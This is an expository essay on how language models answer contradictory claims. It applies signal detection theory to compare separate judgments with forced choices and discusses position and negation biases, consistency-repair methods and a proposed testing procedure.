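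It's harder to tell whether a very small preference is real. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, they gave their most common verdict 86.4% of the time, although their separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether these consistent verdicts reflected small differences in quality or some irrelevant feature.

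A 2026 experiment with gambles found a similar conflict, which coarse scales can't explain because the models could name any price. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, each contrasting a likely small prize with an unlikely large one. To illustrate, a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 30% chance of winning $30 are both worth $9 on average, but the first is safer. In separate conversations, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between the two gambles and set a selling price for each.

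Let *c* be how often a model chooses the safer gamble and *v* how often it prices that gamble higher, counting a tie as half. The chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree is:

inconsistency = *c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*

The models' choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48.4% of cases at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in 9.5%. Random choices and prices would disagree 50% of the time, but equally often in both directions, so noise alone doesn't explain the 48.4%.

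Subtracting the second term of the formula from the first leaves *c* − *v*, so the models chose the safer gamble 29.4 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest settings, the gap was still 20.1 points. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. One explanation is that people focus on the probability of winning when they choose a gamble and on the size of the prize when they price one. The experiment didn't test whether this also explains the pattern in models.

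Many of the gambles were worth about the same, so neither choice was wrong, and the models' accuracy can't be judged from their inconsistency. The models were much more consistent when one gamble was clearly better. Factual questions may be more like the gambles with a clearly better option when the model knows the answer, because it has no reason to choose the false claim. When it doesn't know, the question's format may have more influence on which claim it favors.

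## Why comparing two claims can help, and when it cannot

When a model doesn't know which of two claims is true, the wording and layout of the question can decide its answer. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate that influence from the model's knowledge. It comes from research on how well people and machines detect a faint signal, such as a dim light, against background noise. An observer's answers depend on how clearly the signal stands out and on how much evidence the observer requires before saying "yes".

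### Two scores and a threshold

Suppose a model scores each claim on the evidence in its favor. True claims average +0.6 and false ones −0.6, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each score independently, so a false claim sometimes outscores a true one. When the model judges claims separately, it accepts any claim that scores above a fixed threshold. In a forced choice between two claims, it picks the one with the higher score. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from any model.

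A threshold of 0 favors neither answer, while a threshold of +1 represents a bias towards "no". Several experiments have measured this kind of bias. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, models' support for a set of value statements fell from 74.5% to 60.7% when the models had to answer yes or no instead of using a scale.

With the threshold at +1, a true claim needs at least 0.4 of favorable noise to pass, which happens 34.5% of the time. A false claim needs at least 1.6, which happens 5.5% of the time. The chance that the model accepts the true claim and rejects the false one is therefore 0.345 × 0.945, or about 33%. The other figures for separate judgments are calculated the same way. Because of rounding, the columns may not add up to 100%.

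| Result for the pair | Separate, threshold +1 | Separate, threshold 0 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judgments right | 33% | 53% | 80% |
| Both claims rejected | 62% | 20% | 0% |
| Both claims accepted | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Full reversal | 4% | 7.5% | 20% |

For the forced choice, only the difference between the two scores matters. It averages 1.2 in favor of the true claim and has a standard deviation of √2, because it contains the noise from both scores. The model picks the true claim when the difference is positive:

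P(correct choice) = Φ(1.2/√2) ≈ 0.80

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula because a bias that makes the model equally reluctant to accept either claim cancels out.

Removing the bias accounts for about half of the gain from the forced choice. With the threshold at +1, 64% of the separate judgments are right. Moving the threshold to 0 removes the bias and raises that share to 73%. The forced choice is right 80% of the time, because each choice draws on two scores instead of one.

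### More right answers and more full reversals

Out of 1,000 pairs, the model with the "no" bias gets 326 fully right, gives incoherent answers on 638 and fully reverses 36. A forced choice resolves the 638 incoherent pairs, 476 correctly and 162 wrongly. This raises full reversals from 36 to 198, even though the evidence is the same. Without the bias, they would rise from 75 to 198.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because a full reversal, unlike an incoherent pair, gives the user no warning. A user who discarded the incoherent pairs would keep only 362 answers, but 90% of them would be right. Settling the other 638 adds 476 right answers and 162 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good.

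In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical claims. They tested it on 200 pairs, each made up of a true statement from a research paper and a corrupted version. The trained model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs, and was right in 84.1% of those. It therefore judged both statements correctly in about 69 pairs, reversed them in about 13, and gave both the same verdict in 118.

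Separate answers can also predict how well a forced choice should do. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If *H* is the share of true claims that a model accepts, *F* is the share of false claims that it accepts, and *z* is the inverse of Φ, then:

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

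Sensitivity (*d*′) measures how far apart the scores of true and false claims lie, and the criterion (*c*) measures the bias. In the illustration, *d*′ is 1.2 and, with the "no" bias, *c* is 1. The predicted accuracy of a forced choice is Φ(*d*′/√2).

Cheng and colleagues' trained model accepted 48.5% of true statements and about 21% of false ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.77. With that *d*′, the model should be right in a forced choice about 71% of the time, compared with 64% if it judged each statement separately and a coin toss decided whenever the verdicts matched. The researchers intend the model for such comparisons, but they calculated its pairwise scores from its verdicts on single statements, so the 71% prediction is untested.

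### A bias that favors one option

Position bias doesn't cancel, because it raises one score and not the other. The next table adds a bonus to whichever claim comes first.

| Bonus for the first claim | Correct when the true claim is first | Correct when the false claim is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 29% | 64% |

With a bonus of 2, the forced choice is no more accurate than separate judgments with a strong "no" bias, so position bias has erased the whole gain and also hidden the contradictions.

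Asking in both orders limits the errors that the bonus causes. If the two evidence scores stay the same and the bonus is 1, the model picks the same claim both times for 62% of pairs, and 90% of those picks are right. In the other 38%, the scores are within 1 point of each other, so the bonus decides the pick. If a user can see the probability the model gives each option, averaging the score differences from the two orders removes the bonus and restores the 80% accuracy.

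But a bias can also attach to the claim itself. Suppose a model scores every negated sentence one point too low. It would be correct 94% of the time when the false claim is negated and 56% when the true claim is negated, the same figures as for a position bonus of 1. Reversing the order doesn't reveal this bias, because the negated claim is scored too low in either position. A bias like this is plausible, since the open models in *How Language Models Process Negation* did much worse on negated prompts than on positive ones.

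Style can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, it swayed the judges far more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately, so comparing made those judges more biased overall.

### Shared and separate noise

The illustration assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent, but real scores can share some noise. For example, a model may score every claim about an unfamiliar topic too low. Shared noise cancels in a comparison, just as a shared bias does. If the noise in the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the forced choice would be right 88% of the time instead of 80%.

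Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of this variation is shared by answers to the same prompt, using scores from 0 to 100 that GPT-5 gave to chatbot answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%. When GPT-5 scored answers separately, the two scores tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell to 3.9% when it compared the answers directly, and agreement with the reference ratings rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each tie as half right.

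The most relevant result covers 3,662 pairs of answers that tied when scored separately, although the reference ratings favored one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. In the illustration, a forced choice settles about 75% of the incoherent pairs correctly. Landesberg's pairs differ in quality, not truth, and GPT-5 was allowed to declare a tie. But they show that a comparison can reveal a usable preference even when the separate verdicts are identical.

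The 80% in the illustration is optimistic for a claim and its negation, like the two claims about Canberra. A model may recall one fact and reverse the score for the negation, in which case the second score adds no information. The forced choice would then be right 73% of the time, the same as unbiased separate judgments, and its only benefit would be to remove the bias. If the model instead ignores the word "not", both claims get the same score and the answer depends on the layout of the question.

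Comparing two texts also cancels fewer shared errors when the texts have little in common. In *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), researchers tried to improve probability estimates by having GPT-4o compare unrelated passages. This worked no better than asking for each probability directly, which the paper attributes to comparisons between such different texts being unreliable.

### When the evidence favors the false claim

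The two averages can also be swapped, so that false claims average +0.6 and true ones −0.6. A widespread misconception could cause this, because the false version appears more often than the true one in the model's training text. With the "no" bias, separate judgments then fully reverse 33% of pairs and give contradictory answers on another 64%. A forced choice removes every contradiction but fully reverses 80% of pairs. Repeating the question or changing the order doesn't help, because the model's evidence favors the false claim.

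Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found both kinds of model in a test of negated statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models judged each statement separately, though the statements came from 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, answered "False" to nearly everything. Their criteria were 2.6 for OLMo 2 7B and 3.0 for Apertus 1.5 8B, so they looked much the same from their answers alone.

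OLMo 2 leaned slightly less towards "False" when a statement was true (*d*′ = +0.80), while Apertus leaned more towards it (*d*′ = −0.88). If each model had been given a true and a false statement and picked the one for which it leaned less towards "False", OLMo 2 would have been right about 71% of the time and Apertus about 27%. A forced choice could therefore have helped OLMo 2 overcome its bias, but it would have made Apertus wrong more often than right. Laubrock didn't test this choice, so these percentages are only calculated from *d*′.

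Apertus did hold the right information, since a linear probe separated all the true statements from the false ones in both models. The models' answers may have depended on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not", although Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised the *d*′ of the answers to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could register. So Apertus needed further training, which changed how it used the information it already had in its answers.

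A model may also have no usable evidence about which claim is true. If its scores for the two claims don't differ, a forced choice between them would be random. Before Cheng and colleagues trained their model, it rejected 38.5% of true statements and 38.0% of false ones. It gave different verdicts on the two statements in 42 pairs (21%) and was right in 17 of those (40.5%), which is compatible with guessing.

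### How literally to take the model

Bias and evidence are only roughly separable in practice. Laubrock also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and varied the share of AI texts that the prompt announced. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by an average of 1.19 but changed *d*′ by only 0.14. This is close to the theory's assumption that *d*′ stays constant, though the change in *d*′ was too large to dismiss as chance in 28 of 72 comparisons.

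*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) calls the use of this theory for language models "functional, not literal". Cacioli tested how well the probabilities that three small models gave their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, which violates the theory's assumption of equal noise. If true claims in the illustration had a standard deviation of 1.5, the forced choice would be right 75% of the time instead of 80%, but a bias shared by both claims would still cancel out.

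The predicted link between the two formats also failed in that experiment. Sensitivity estimates from a four-option test were on average 1.9 higher than those from the models' probabilities, a very large gap on this scale. The two estimates may measure different abilities, since the probabilities concerned answers the models wrote themselves, while the four-option test used options the researchers supplied. The wrong options may also have been too easy to rule out, because Llama 3 8B chose correctly 97.5% of the time. Either way, the prediction Φ(*d*′/√2) still needs to be tested by running the forced choice.

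### Other ways to restore consistency

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared GPT-4's answers to opposite questions asked separately and together. They first asked for the probabilities of opposite events in separate prompts, such as women holding more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and women holding half or fewer. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of 175 pairs. When the researchers told the model to write out the opposite question before answering and to answer both at once, that share fell to 2.9%.

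Other kinds of contradiction didn't become less common. Large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and large violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase is only five more cases, so they may be noise. Nobody could check whether the forecasts had become more accurate, because the events hadn't happened yet. Answering both questions together makes the two scores consistent with each other, but it doesn't necessarily make either one more accurate.

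*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses a logical constraint solver instead. Its system, REFLEX, collects a model's true/false judgments and its confidence in each. It links every claim to its negation with a rule that exactly one of them is true, then asks the model for other statements that would imply the claim. The solver looks for a way to make the judgments consistent with the smallest total penalty, where reversing a judgment carries a larger penalty if the model was confident in it.

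In an example from the University of Rochester's *Summary of “Language Models with Rationality” (REFLEX system)* (2023), the model rejected both "Heating ice will leave a puddle" and its negation. But it accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting results in a puddle. Changing its judgment of the first claim to "true" makes that judgment consistent with the other three.

For a pair with no other statements attached, the solver would do the same as the forced choice in the illustration. If the model has rejected both claims, reversing the less confident rejection means accepting the claim with the higher score. A full reversal breaks no rule, so the solver does not change it. Anything REFLEX adds beyond the forced choice must therefore come from the related statements, which can also be wrong. For example, one chain of reasoning led to the conclusion that some people don't mind not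 breathing for an hour.

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. The Rochester summary reports one result in which consistency rose from 88% to 96% and accuracy rose from 74% to 75%. The system removed many contradictions, but few of the repairs turned a wrong final answer into a right one.

Later methods that use a solver help more when the solver has facts that didn't come from the model. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks each new answer against the stated problem and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver returns a set of answers that can't all be true. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), a solver used a formal knowledge base to work out whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. GPT-5.4 answered 43.9% of 180 questions correctly without feedback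 and 97.8% after feedback that contained only the solver's verdict. With corrective hints in the feedback, its accuracy rose to only 67.2%. These gains are much larger than REFLEX's, but the feedback gave the model outside evidence.

A third approach is to delete the conflicting details. Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT look for contradictions in text written by four models and rewrite the sentences to remove them. This removed between 76.3% and 89.5% of the contradictions and kept at least 95% of the informative content. Smaller open models did much worse, and Vicuna 13B removed only 25.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text.

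Deletion can remove a true statement along with a false one. One model generated text that called the PlayStation 4 both the eighth and the fourth generation of PlayStation consoles. The fourth is correct, but the revised text gives only the console's release year, 2013. That loss is acceptable for contraries, which are often both false. A contradictory pair always contains one true claim, so deleting both statements always discards it. Deletion also can't find a full reversal.

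*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tries to make a set of claims consistent while keeping as many of them as possible. For a single contradictory pair, deleting either claim satisfies this rule, so the rule doesn't identify the false one. The method also relies on a language model to judge consistency, and according to the paper, those judgments can vary with the prompt and get worse as the number of claims grows.

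### A procedure to test

A practical procedure could combine separate judgments with a forced choice and bring in outside evidence where the model's answers depend on the layout.

1. Ask about each claim in its own conversation, with the same neutral wording, and save both answers.
2. In two new conversations that don't show those answers, ask the model to choose between the claims, once in each order.
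3. If the claims are not true contradictories, add a "neither or unknown" option. If both could be true, add "both" as well.
4. If the two orders give the same answer, accept it provisionally. If they disagree, consult a reliable document, a calculation or an expert.

The new conversations matter because a model may repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context. Asking it to reflect again is a poor way to settle a disagreement, since reflection without new evidence can change correct answers to wrong ones.

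Repeating each comparison makes the result steadier. Yagubyan found that the majority of 11 repetitions matched the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average, and that the least stable questions needed 15. But repetition only averages out variation between runs. If the evidence favors the false claim, more runs will produce the same wrong answer, and so will presenting the claims in both orders. Anyone using the procedure should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that were the same in both orders.

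Testing the procedure would require contradictory pairs with known answers, including some common misconceptions. The true claim should be the negated one in half of the pairs, so that a bias against negation shows up as a gap between the two halves. The model's answers to each claim separately give *d*′, and Φ(*d*′/√2) then predicts its forced-choice accuracy. Lower accuracy than predicted would suggest that comparing the claims adds a bias, while higher accuracy would suggest that the claims share noise or that seeing both helps the model recall the facts.

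With 500 pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the 73% expected when the negation adds no information. The results should list fully right, incoherent, fully reversed and undecided pairs separately. In another set of conversations, researchers could start from the same separate answers and ask the model to reconsider them freely. This would show how often free reconsideration reverses a correct pair, and whether a forced choice on the same pair does so less often.
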